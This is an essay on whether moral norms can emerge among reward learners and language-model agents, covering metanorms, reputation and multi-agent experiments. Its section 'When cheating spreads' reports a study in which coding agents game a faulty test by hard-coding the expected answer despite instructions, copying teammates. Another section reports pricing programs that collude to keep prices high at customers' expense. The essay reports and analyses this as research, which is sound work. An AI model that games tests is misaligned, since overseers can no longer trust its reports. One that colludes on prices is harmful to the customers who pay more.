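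Even when punishment is useful, agents may leave it to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, because everyone benefits when defectors start cooperating, including cooperators who avoided the burden of punishing them. If these second-order free riders do better than the punishers, punishers become rare and defectors return. Punishing the second-order free riders only moves the problem up a level, because someone has to take on that burden too.

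In Axelrod's 1986 model, each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. When an agent defects, it gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. It defects whenever its boldness is greater than the chance of being seen, which varies at random. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave more copies and the least successful leave none. Punishment alone did not reliably prevent defection. Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who saw a defection and did not punish it. With the metanorm, the norm against defection became established in all five runs of 100 generations.

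Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but much later it had usually collapsed.

The collapse begins once the norm has made defection rare. When everyone is fully vengeful, the stable level of boldness is 4/169, so agents defect only if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4%. An agent that sees one of these defections and ignores it will rarely be caught either. Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, so forgiving agents do better at little risk. Vengefulness then declines until boldness raises payoffs again. A norm that is rarely broken may therefore be losing its enforcers without any outward sign. Raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because more defections were seen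 and agents that failed to punish were caught more often.

Other changes destroyed the norm quickly. One cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the loss to the agent imposing it to a tenth. Galan and Izquierdo consider this more realistic, since people who criticise a latecomer rarely criticise colleagues for staying silent. They also think the metanorm can last only if the same trait governs punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, replicated the model with results that mostly supported Axelrod, and did not find this link necessary.

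Axelrod's model is also hard to apply to reward learners because its agents multiply by doing better than others. A punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9, so punishing can put an agent ahead of a rival even though it lowers the agent's own score. For a learner that compares its own rewards with and without punishing, only the loss of 2 counts. It would learn to punish if others penalised it for not punishing, or if its punishment prevented enough later harm. Each defection takes 1 from a bystander, so, ignoring discounting, a bystander who punishes alone gains if one punishment prevents more than two future defections. Even then, it would do better if somebody else punished first.

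People sometimes punish others to their own detriment. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, attribute this to a predisposition to punish those who violate norms that benefit the group, even when it leaves the punisher worse off than other members. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, compared this idea with the theory that people punish to get better treatment in their own exchanges. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, participants behaved as the exchange theory predicted. Such punishment may therefore involve less devotion to the group than it appears to, and be closer to something a reward learner could acquire.

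### Reputation

Agents can also enforce a norm, at little loss to themselves, by refusing to help those with a bad reputation. Under *indirect reciprocity*, an agent that helps a stranger gains a reputation that leads other strangers to help it later. If giving help lowers an agent's reward by 1 and receiving help raises it by 3, helping increases the agent's total reward when the good reputation it earns brings, on average, more than a third of an extra favour later.

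The simplest rule for assigning reputations is that helping is good and refusing is bad. Under this rule, if Ann refuses to help Bob, a known cheat, she gets a bad reputation, and Carl then gets one for refusing to help Ann. Soon nobody can shun anyone without damaging their own reputation. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation* (Salahshour, 2022) reviews the usual remedy, which is to take into account the reputation of the person who asked for help, so that Ann can refuse Bob without harming her own. This begins to resemble a moral distinction between justified and unjustified refusal, although the agents need only a table with four entries to apply it.

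More refined rules could take into account Ann's own reputation beforehand, or even the one before that, and the number of possible rules grows rapidly. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, found that this extra detail isn't needed, because the simplest of the rules that produced the most cooperation (more than 90%) ignored past reputations. They infer that simple moral principles can sustain cooperation even in complex environments.

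Keeping track of everybody still takes effort. If each agent holds an opinion of every other, 20 agents hold 380 opinions and 1,000 agents hold 999,000. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives this as a reason why reputation alone cannot explain cooperation in large societies, where people vote, pay taxes and drive among strangers. Simulated societies of language-model agents suggest something similar. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents that helped selectively did best when others' characters were visible, while indiscriminate helpers did best when they were hidden. Gossip and public records let agents share the work of tracking reputations, but they also let agents lie about one another.

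### When one game affects another

Most models of reputation use a single game, so agents judge one another on how they cooperate and respond by cooperating or not. Salahshour links two games. Agents first play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. They then play Snow Drift, another name for Chicken, in which each can play hard or soft. Two soft players get 3 each, two hard players get 0, and a hard player who meets a soft one gets 5 while the soft player gets 1.

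The difficulty in Snow Drift is to avoid a clash. Both players want to be the hard one, and if neither gives way they both get 0. What happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle who gives way. In the equilibrium that Salahshour describes, one player cooperates and then plays hard, while the other defects, plays soft with cooperators and would play hard with a fellow defector:

| Player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snow Drift | Total |
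|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, then plays hard | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects, then gives way to the cooperator | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If the cooperator switched to defecting, it would get 1 in the first game and at most 1 in the second, where it would face a hard player. Its total would fall from 5 to at most 2. The defector also cannot gain by switching, because playing hard against the cooperator would bring 0 instead of 1. Cooperation survives because others, out of self-interest, give way to those who cooperate. The general condition is that a player loses less by cooperating (here 1, the difference between mutual defection and being exploited) than it gains by having the hard role instead of the soft one (here 4).

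Salahshour also simulated populations in which successful strategies leave more offspring. For a wide range of starting points, a rule of deferring to cooperators took hold, usually alongside some continuing defection. But when the second game was a Stag Hunt, where the players want to match each other, cooperation arose only from special starting conditions, and never in a population that began with equal numbers of every strategy. When the second game was another Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation did not evolve, because defecting was best whatever the partner had done before.

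Salahshour compares a moral system to a Trojan horse, since agents adopt it to avoid costly clashes and it brings cooperation with it. The comparison is apt, but agents could also come to honour a sacrifice that helps no one, because the condition includes the cost of cooperating but not the benefit to anybody. A press release on the German news service idw connects this with honour killings and severe punishments. That is a large extrapolation from a model with eight strategies, though it fits Boyd and Richerson's finding that enforcement can uphold almost anything.

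Whether the rule in Salahshour's model counts as a moral norm is also debatable. Curry and colleagues hold that moral norms are solutions to problems of cooperation, and by that definition the rule qualifies when the cooperation is useful. If a moral norm has to protect somebody's welfare, the rule qualifies only by chance, because the agents would defer just as readily to those who had made a pointless sacrifice.

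### Have humans already done it?

People seem to offer a precedent, since they follow moral norms and their brains learn partly from reward. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) reviews evidence that fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation all rest on reciprocity, and that people learn these norms through reward and punishment.

Some of this evidence comes from the Trust Game. An investor can pass money to a trustee, and the amount is multiplied, often by four, before the trustee receives it. The trustee then decides how much to send back. Investors typically pass on about half of their money, and trustees return about half of what they receive. When people can give money away but have no earlier favour to repay, they give about 28%. FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity.

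Brain scans taken during repeated trust games show activity in the caudate, a region involved in processing reward. The activity follows the *prediction error*, the difference between what the investor expected and what the partner did. Reinforcement-learning programs use the same kind of error to adjust their estimates. As investors got to know a partner, the signal came earlier in the exchange, which suggests they had formed a view of the partner's character. Other studies found activity in reward regions when people cooperated, received fair offers, or punished unfair ones at a cost to themselves.

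These findings suggest that people plausibly use reward learning to find out whom to trust. They are weaker evidence that reward teaches people to value trustworthiness, since someone who already cared about fairness would presumably also enjoy a fair offer. Trustees return money even in anonymous games played only once, so they can't be acting only in the hope that their partner will repay them. They may be following a habit from ordinary life, where they do meet people again. Binmore notes that nearly all subjects end up defecting after about ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Much of the feedback that FeldmanHall and colleagues describe is also social, such as scorn from classmates. Scorn punishes only people who mind what others think, and an agent rewarded solely with berries would have no reason to mind.

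In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues more broadly that morality can be learned. Railton compares learning to notice and respond to what matters ethically, such as harm, intention or a broken promise, with learning a language. General-purpose learners now seem able to extract a great deal of linguistic structure by trying to predict what comes next, although linguists once thought that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar without an inborn one. In Railton's view, infants learn about people in much the same way. They depend on the adults around them and need to predict what those adults will do, so they build a model of the adults' aims, beliefs and reliability. The same model can represent how an action affects somebody else.

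Railton cites evidence from child development. By nine months, infants can tell a person's goal from their behaviour. Around their first birthday, they begin to distinguish intentional from unintentional acts. In their second year, they try to help an adult who is struggling with a task, even a stranger, without being encouraged or promised a reward. Toddlers who have worked with a new partner share what they gained. At three or four, children question an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and they share their gains with a partner who got too little.

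Railton finds a trace of this social learning in adults as well. About 70% to 90% of Railton's students said they would wave five workers off a track to save them from a runaway trolley, even though the wave would draw another person into the trolley's path. But 60% to 70% would not beckon one person onto the track to stop the trolley, although this gesture would also kill one and save five. Hearing that a roommate had beckoned lowered the students' trust in the roommate, while hearing that the roommate had waved mostly left it unchanged. Railton suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it. The students answered by electronic keypad in a lecture course, and Railton calls the results only suggestive.

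If Railton is right, an artificial system might learn ethical sensitivity the same way it learns everything else, without human feelings. But the learning Railton describes is mainly prediction, which is different from reward. An agent could learn to predict what people find unfair and use this to cheat them. Railton replies that people who do this can exploit a community of trust but cannot build one. That may well be true of groups, but it gives an individual exploiter in a trusting group no reason to change. Railton also supposes that infants begin with curiosity and a default readiness to trust and cooperate. A learner with those dispositions is already more like an agent with an intrinsic reward than one that receives only its own payoff.

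Other researchers think that much more is inborn. FeldmanHall and colleagues mention the idea of a universal moral grammar, which the legal scholar John Mikhail and others have defended. On this view, children judge unfamiliar cases in ways their experience could not have taught them, so they must have some innate moral knowledge. Railton answers that an infant's experience is far richer than this argument assumes. He also points out that moral judgement in adults relies on brain networks that also serve memory, imagination and thinking about other minds, with no sign of a separate moral module. This second point is weaker, because an inborn moral disposition could use general-purpose networks, and we cannot tell from the brain areas an adult uses whether the ability was inborn or learned. Early helping is similarly hard to interpret, because an 18-month-old has had time to learn to help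 and may also have been born inclined to.

### What evolution selected for and what people want

The human precedent also depends on what counts as reward. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but the motives it produced can still be unselfish. A parent who sits up with a sick child usually wants the child to get better and isn't thinking about descendants.

Building on this difference, the cognitive scientists Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber and the biologist Jean-Baptiste André argue in a 2013 paper that human fairness evolved because people could choose their partners. Those who took too much lost their partners to others, and those who accepted too little got less than they could have. Of our two workers, the first contributes 8 of the 12 units. Two workers like that would produce 16 together and could take 8 each, so the first has no reason to accept less than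 8 from a slower partner. The slower worker could get only 4 with an equally slow partner, and so has no reason to refuse 4. Competition for partners leads to the split by desert, which the formulas for altruism and inequality aversion could produce only by coincidence.

For this to work, changing partners has to be easy and equals have to split equally. The result also leaves out anyone who can contribute nothing, because they have nothing to bargain with, though most people would say they are still due something. Baumard, André and Sperber do not claim that people make these calculations. They suggest that the most reliable way to seem a fair partner is to be one, because a person who is fair only when watched will sometimes misjudge whether anyone is watching. Selection for success in finding partners could then have produced people who care about fairness for its own sake.

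A mathematical result in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2015) supports the general possibility. In the model, preferences evolve according to the material payoffs they bring. Purely selfish preferences are unstable if similar individuals are even slightly more likely than chance to meet each other. Stable preferences give some weight to doing what would be best if others did the same, and this weight increases with how often similar individuals meet.

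Evolution shows, or at least makes it very likely, that a process with no moral aim can produce creatures with moral motives. But evolution shaped both the learners and what they find rewarding, whereas training on a fixed payoff changes only the learner. If an agent's reward corresponds to reproductive success in humans, the precedent is encouraging, but it took a very long time and a particular kind of social life. If the reward corresponds to what the human brain finds rewarding, people started out already disposed to enjoy company and approval and to be troubled by others' distress.

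### Behaviour and judgement

Skyrms's critics raised an objection that applies to most of these models. The philosopher Justin D'Arms argued that explaining why people divide a cake equally does not explain why they think they ought to. Kitcher made a similar point in a 1999 commentary on Skyrms's book. It is worth showing that natural selection can produce and maintain behaviour that fits our sense of justice, but this need not explain the concepts and principles we use to judge that behaviour.

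Divide-the-cake illustrates the gap. If two players each claim 8, both get nothing, but neither has grounds for complaint because the model doesn't represent complaints. Models of metanorms and reputation go further, since their agents react to what others do to third parties. But vengefulness in Axelrod's model is a probability of imposing a fine. It doesn't distinguish an agent that condemns defection from one that fines defectors to avoid being fined itself, and the agents in that model are of the second kind.

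One reply draws on the philosopher William Harms, who argued in *Adaptation and Moral Realism* (2000) that signals get their meaning from the history that shaped them. A monkey's alarm call can be true or false because such calls persisted by occurring when predators were near and sending other monkeys to safety. Moral language could have acquired its meaning in a similar way. If a group's members came to use a signal for harmful acts, and it led others to avoid or punish those acts, the signal would work rather like "wrong", and a member that used it for a harmless act would be making a mistake. Models of evolution can include signals, so they may be able to include judgement too.

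This partly answers D'Arms and Kitcher by suggesting how a population that had only behaviour could come to have correct and incorrect verdicts. But the signal's content would depend on its history, and the same process could produce a signal marking agents that fail to throw away their morning berry. Joyce's distinction between helping and judging it wrong not to help also still applies, because a call that reliably gets someone punished need not express the thought that they deserve it.

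## What norms have appeared in experiments with artificial agents?

Researchers have put learning programs and language models into many of the situations that game theory describes, without writing justice, fairness or altruism into the reward. Groups of these agents have learned to enforce taboos, agreed on names, kept prices high and shut out minorities. Few of these patterns look moral, and some may not be norms. Much depends on what the researchers supplied instead of a moral reward, which was sometimes the rule itself or a bonus for enforcing it.

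### Enforcing a food taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed eight learners at a time in a small world with 24 types of berry. A berry was worth 4 points, but one type was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent earned only 1 point from each further berry. Groups left to themselves never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came so long after eating it.

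In a second condition, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had an offender's colour, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The groups first became better at hitting offenders and then learned to avoid the berry.

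In a third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. At first this led to more offences and more punishment. Later, these agents ate fewer forbidden berries and spent less time poisoned than the groups with one taboo, even though twice as many types were forbidden. Köster and colleagues suggest that the pointless taboo gave the agents more practice in punishing. It may also have kept their punishment accurate, since some groups with one taboo went back to shooting innocent agents and the groups with two did not. The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because punishing for a useless rule wastes points.

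The agents learned to enforce and obey the taboos, but the researchers wrote both taboos and rewarded the enforcers. That reward removes the usual problem of who bears the burden of punishing. Köster and colleagues say they have not shown the norms emerging.

The useful taboo has little moral content either. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so the rule is closer to health advice than to a rule against hitting. A punished agent loses 35 points at once, as much as the poison takes from nearly 12 later berries. The bounty is the same for both taboos, so an agent that hasn't worked out which berry is poisonous can't tell the useful rule from the pointless one.

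### Punishing what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not fix the content of the rule in advance. In one of their games, berries are red, green or blue, and agents can replant a patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so all agents gain if the group concentrates on one. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green, so none prefers blue. All of them would also rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent has probably been eating berries that others planted.

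Agents can zap one another. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards removes it for a while and deducts 10 points. All agents can see a record of who zapped whom and in what situation. Each agent uses this record to train a predictor of whether the group would zap an agent in a given situation. It receives a bonus for zapping when the group is predicted to do so, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it is not. This intrinsic reward is not a moral one, because it rewards agents for punishing whatever the others punish.

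Early in training, the agents zap one another for many reasons, such as to reach a berry. The bonus magnifies whatever weak pattern appears. On average, one colour came to cover more than half of the field, and the groups collected more reward than groups without the bonus, even after subtracting the punishments. They did not zap more often in this game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. Planting the dominant colour became safer than free riding or planting a rival colour. The dominant colour varied between groups, and some settled on blue.

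This is a fairly good case of an emergent norm. The researchers did not choose the colour, groups under the same conditions settled on different ones, and the reactions of other agents helped to keep each group's choice in place. The colour is a convention, but the pressure on grey agents is more interesting because it resembles a demand for fairness, namely that those who benefit from planting should do some of it. However, the agents learned both norms in the same way, from the same record, and nothing in their reward makes free riding more serious than planting the wrong colour.

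The groups did best when the researchers stopped the predictor's learning partway through training. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the predictor continued to learn, and the group's reward rose sharply and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues are not sure why, but one possibility they raise is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the predictor receives no more examples of it and loses its ability to predict the group's disapproval, so the behaviour returns. The norm in Axelrod's model also began to collapse when violations became rare, but there the cause was that forgiving agents did better.

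### Agreeing on a name

In the language-model experiments below, the researchers describe the game and its points to the model in words. They don't change the model's internal settings by training it on the game. An agent adapts only because the text it receives includes its earlier rounds, so its points are closer to an instruction than to a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 such agents at random. In each round, each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters as a name. According to Anagnou and Salge, both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not, and the instructions told each agent to maximise its own points. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the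 four models, the whole group was using one name by about the fifteenth round. The fourth model, which was the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but the agents settled on some much more often than others, even when they showed no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in a version with two names, M and Q. Agents almost always kept their name after a match and switched after a mismatch, but by the third round they favoured M. After two failures, agents with one history chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore turned up in more successful matches, which led more agents to keep it. Testing each agent's first choice individually would not have revealed this bias.

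A follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026), which Anagnou and Salge describe, found that such biases grow with the size of the group. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probabilities of choosing a word and used them to simulate very large groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The outcome in a small group therefore depends partly on its history, but in a large group the model's biases can determine it in advance, which makes the agreement look less like a convention.

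Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name. A large enough minority of these agents made all the others switch to it, and the minority had to be larger when the group was biased towards the established name.

These naming conventions are not moral norms, since nobody is worse off if the agents settle on one letter instead of another. The sanction is also peculiar, because a mismatch takes 50 points from both players, so an agent that "punishes" an unusual name loses as much as its partner. It does this by sticking to its habit, without objecting to anything.

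### Giving, punishing, and punishing the punishers

Other experiments, several of which Anagnou and Salge summarise, gave language models games in which one agent can help or harm another. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had twelve copies of the same model decide over twelve rounds how much to give to one another. Each agent wrote its strategy as a single sentence. The better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could pay to punish, Claude agents did so sparingly and ended up with somewhat more resources, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

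A norm of giving, backed by occasional punishment of those who give nothing, is much more plausibly moral than a shared letter or colour, because it sustains cooperation and concerns what agents do for one another. The agents also wrote their strategies in ordinary language, so they could state reasons for giving, though the stated reasons may not be what led them to give. But their instructions were to finish with as many units as possible, and survival depended on the score, so giving could have spread simply because it improved the givers' scores.

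Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) gave language models a version of Axelrod's game, and the models developed metanorms, punishing those who let cheats off. But when the prompts made agents highly bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of ten runs, and the agents that punished cheating were themselves punished. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to other agents judging such punishment to be "behavior that disrupted order". Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour allows for a society like this one, where agents used the language of good conduct to justify punishing those who punished cheats.

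Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game. In a typical version, four players each have 10 units and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each unit a player contributes returns only half a unit to that player, but all four finish with 20 units if everyone contributes everything. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed far less than some ordinary language models. The reasoning models may have calculated that contributing reduces a player's own payoff, while the ordinary models may have imitated generous human examples. If both explanations are right, better reasoning about one's own payoff can remove a norm learned by imitation.

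These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the differences between them may not carry over to their successors. Results in the donor game also varied between runs of the same model. The contrast between models is still informative because giving rose in one population and fell in another under the same rules and points. This suggests that outcomes also depended on the model, and that Anagnou and Salge's argument that the outcomes of such experiments follow largely from the payoffs the researchers chose is too strong.

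### Norms from the game or norms from human text?

Much of what a language model brings to an experiment comes from records of human behaviour. People have long written about promises, free riders and bystanders who fail to speak up, and they have written about Axelrod's metanorms since 1986. A model that punishes a free rider may be copying these writings rather than responding to the game. This is a confound, a rival explanation that the experiment cannot rule out.

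Anagnou and Salge use the term *emulated regularity* for a pattern that a model copies from human communities without the social pressure that maintained it there. They illustrate this with a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which a language model answered a factual question correctly, then received it again preceded by the same wrong answer from several other participants. In many cases, the model switched to that answer. The other participants were only lines of text and could not approve or complain, so their reactions could not have maintained the conformity.

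Such a model can also act as though it had a reputation to protect. Bito and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on questions with no correct answer, after other participants had argued for the opposite option. Five of the six conformed more when the ballot carried their name, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. In a real group, other agents could use that sensitivity to enforce a rule.

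It is hard to remove the human influence by disguising the game. In another study that Anagnou and Salge discuss, GPT-4o agents decided whether to visit the El Farol Bar, the setting of a well-known puzzle about crowding. Some left "for the collective good". The behaviour stayed the same when the researchers shortened the name to "Bar", but the model may have recognised the puzzle from its structure. A more promising approach is to compare a model before and after it is trained to follow instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, this training sharply reduced conformity in two families of models, so the conformity probably came from the human text rather than the later training.

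The confound is most serious for the norms that look most moral. The 24 agents could not have learned from human text which of ten letters to agree on in a particular run, so the choice must have come partly from their interaction, even if their habit of repeating what worked came from elsewhere. But a norm of giving and punishing misers could have come from human writing, where both the disposition and the rule are common.

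People don't invent most of their norms either. A child learns to take turns from people who already do. Anagnou and Salge reply that the child joins the community that maintained the rule, and its members can still react if the child pushes in, whereas a language model belongs to no such community until somebody places it in a group. If the others in that group respond to what the model does, a copied rule could become the group's own norm. But this would show only that norms can be passed on to artificial agents, not that they can emerge among them. Learners that start with random behaviour avoid this problem. So far, without a moral reward, they have produced mostly taboos, conventions and bargains.

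### When cheating spreads

Bad conduct can spread among language-model agents too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote programs. One of the tests that checked their work contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault.

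With the model that Vaid used most, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. The table combines two experiments with that model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
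| A teammate's cheat without a label | 64% |
| The same, plus a chat message in which the cheat endorsed the method | 63% |
| The same, plus a chat message in which an honest teammate warned against it | 21% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

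Vaid interprets this through research on *descriptive norms*, psychologists' term for what people see others do. People litter more where others have littered. On this reading, agents learned from the accepted cheat what the group tolerates, and some gave this as their reason, as in "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But the record also showed them a method that worked. Lone agents who saw the trick with no author named cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without it. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the label made a large difference, yet most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

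If a norm is a pattern that members maintain through their reactions, cheating doesn't seem to have been one. An automatic check, not teammates, applied the label. No agent criticised or shunned another for being honest, and encouragement from the cheat had no effect. The honest agent's warning did have an effect, and it upheld the rule against cheating. That rule is a better candidate for the group's norm, although people wrote it.

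Cheating also had little lasting effect. When an agent continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. One would expect a norm to outlast a single task. Cheating could become a norm if agents began to penalise colleagues for reporting faulty tests, much as Horiguchi's agents turned against those who punished cheats.

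The model also matters a great deal here, since the same social situation can corrupt one model and leave another unaffected. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

### Sellers that keep prices high

In Vaid's teams, agents copied one another but gained nothing from one another's cheating. Agents can also do harm by cooperating. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are shops that cooperate by keeping the price high and defect by undercutting each other. The payoffs and the condition for lasting cooperation, a discount factor of at least 1/2, stay the same. But the cooperating shops now form a cartel, and the payoff table leaves out the customers, who pay the higher price.

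Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn to collude without being told to. Two Q-learning programs each chose among 15 prices, saw both prices from the previous period, and received their own profit as reward. They could not communicate. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, their profits reached between 0.7 and 0.9 after hundreds of thousands of periods, depending on how they learned and explored. A price cut set off a temporary price war, after which both programs gradually returned to the high price. The gain fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, and it was also modest when the programs had no memory and so could not retaliate. Both results are consistent with punishment keeping prices high.

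A later study casts doubt on whether the price wars are punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched off the learning. They found the same high prices, and the same price wars after one program cut its price. But when they forced a program to *raise* its price, its rival lowered its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, the two programs ended up in the same pattern whatever prices they started from, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance.

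Undercutting could also be profitable despite the threat. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a program that planned its best response to its partner could have increased its profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop exploring before they find these better plans. When the researchers matched programs with partners from other pairs, coordination fell by 80%. Most programs even undercut an opponent that would have kept its price high for as long as they did, which set off a permanent price war.

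The failure with new partners is not a strong objection to calling the high prices a norm, because norms belong to groups. A British driver who keeps to the left in France will also coordinate badly. The indiscriminate reaction is a stronger objection. A rule could in principle penalise every departure from an agreed price, upwards as well as downwards, but these reactions seem to be a by-product of how each pair's behaviour fits together, and they don't deter profitable departures. It is therefore doubtful that these programs have a norm enforced by sanctions, and the claim that they have a kind of reciprocity is also weaker.

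Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer type of program that can choose any price within a range, and found high prices backed by reward and punishment. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a program could usually gain at most a few hundredths of a percent by deviating. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learners can settle on high prices and keep them forever without any punishment. An observer can therefore learn very little from high prices alone about whether the sellers are enforcing anything.

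### Shutting out a minority

Reputation can support exclusion in much the same way as it supports help. Smit and Santos, in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, divided a population into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, with no difference between the two except the label. Agents met at random, and one of them could pay 1 to give the other 5. A public rule then gave the donor a good or bad reputation. These are four well-known rules:

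| What the donor did | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Shunning | Image Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refused a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

A rule could also judge dealings within a group and between groups by different standards, which makes 256 possible rules. Smit and Santos worked out which behaviour was stable under each. Rules that ignored the groups led to equal treatment, though not always to much cooperation. Under some of the others, the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. About 81% of meetings in such a population are between two members of the majority, so the population would look highly cooperative if we measured only how often agents help.

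A simple calculation suggests why the minority's members don't help even one another. An agent keeps its reputation until its next decision as a donor, and on average it is the possible recipient once before then. If only an agent's own group rewards its good reputation, helping takes 1 from the agent's reward and brings an expected return of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the minority or 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the majority. Helping therefore raises an agent's expected reward in the majority but lowers it in the minority, unless the majority also rewards minority agents with good reputations. This fits Smit and Santos's finding that a majority that always refuses leads the minority to refuse too, but not the other way round. Exclusion removes the minority's own cooperation as well as the majority's help, so an observer who arrived later might see a minority that never helps anyone and conclude that it deserved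 its bad reputation.

The researchers fixed the reputation rule in each case, so the agents learned how to act under the rule, but the rule itself did not emerge. In a set of simulations with 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, found that Stern Judging reliably led to cooperation across both groups. They also tried Stern Judging within groups and Image Scoring between them. Image Scoring counts every refusal to help as bad, including refusing an outsider. Under this mixture, some populations learned to help everyone, but often only the majority ended up benefiting, so exclusion can develop even under a rule that condemns it.

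Discrimination by one group is not stable if the other group as a whole ignores the labels. But learners may not reach fair cooperation even where it would be stable, and when help is worth less, the outcome depends on how many agents initially help those with good reputations.

On Curry and colleagues' account, a moral norm need only solve a problem of cooperation, so majority agents that help each other and maintain good reputations among themselves arguably have one. Most people would still call the arrangement unjust, because it gives a tenth of the population nothing because of a label. An unjust arrangement can be a moral norm if the term is used descriptively. The majority, however, has little incentive to correct the injustice. If all agents helped each other, each would gain 4 from giving once and having one chance to receive. Exclusion reduces this to 3.6 for the majority and 0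 for the minority. Customers in the pricing experiments are in a similar position to the minority, since they can buy less but cannot otherwise affect what the sellers earn. When agents learn only from their own payoffs, the losses of others influence a rule only as far as those others can reward or punish the agents that follow it.

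## How can an observer establish that a group has a norm?

A group can behave alike without having a norm, as animals do when they all drink at the only waterhole. To know whether a group of programs has a norm, an observer therefore has to find out what keeps the shared behaviour in place. Biologists and philosophers who study animals face the same problem, and work on artificial agents starts from their answer.

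### A definition made for animals

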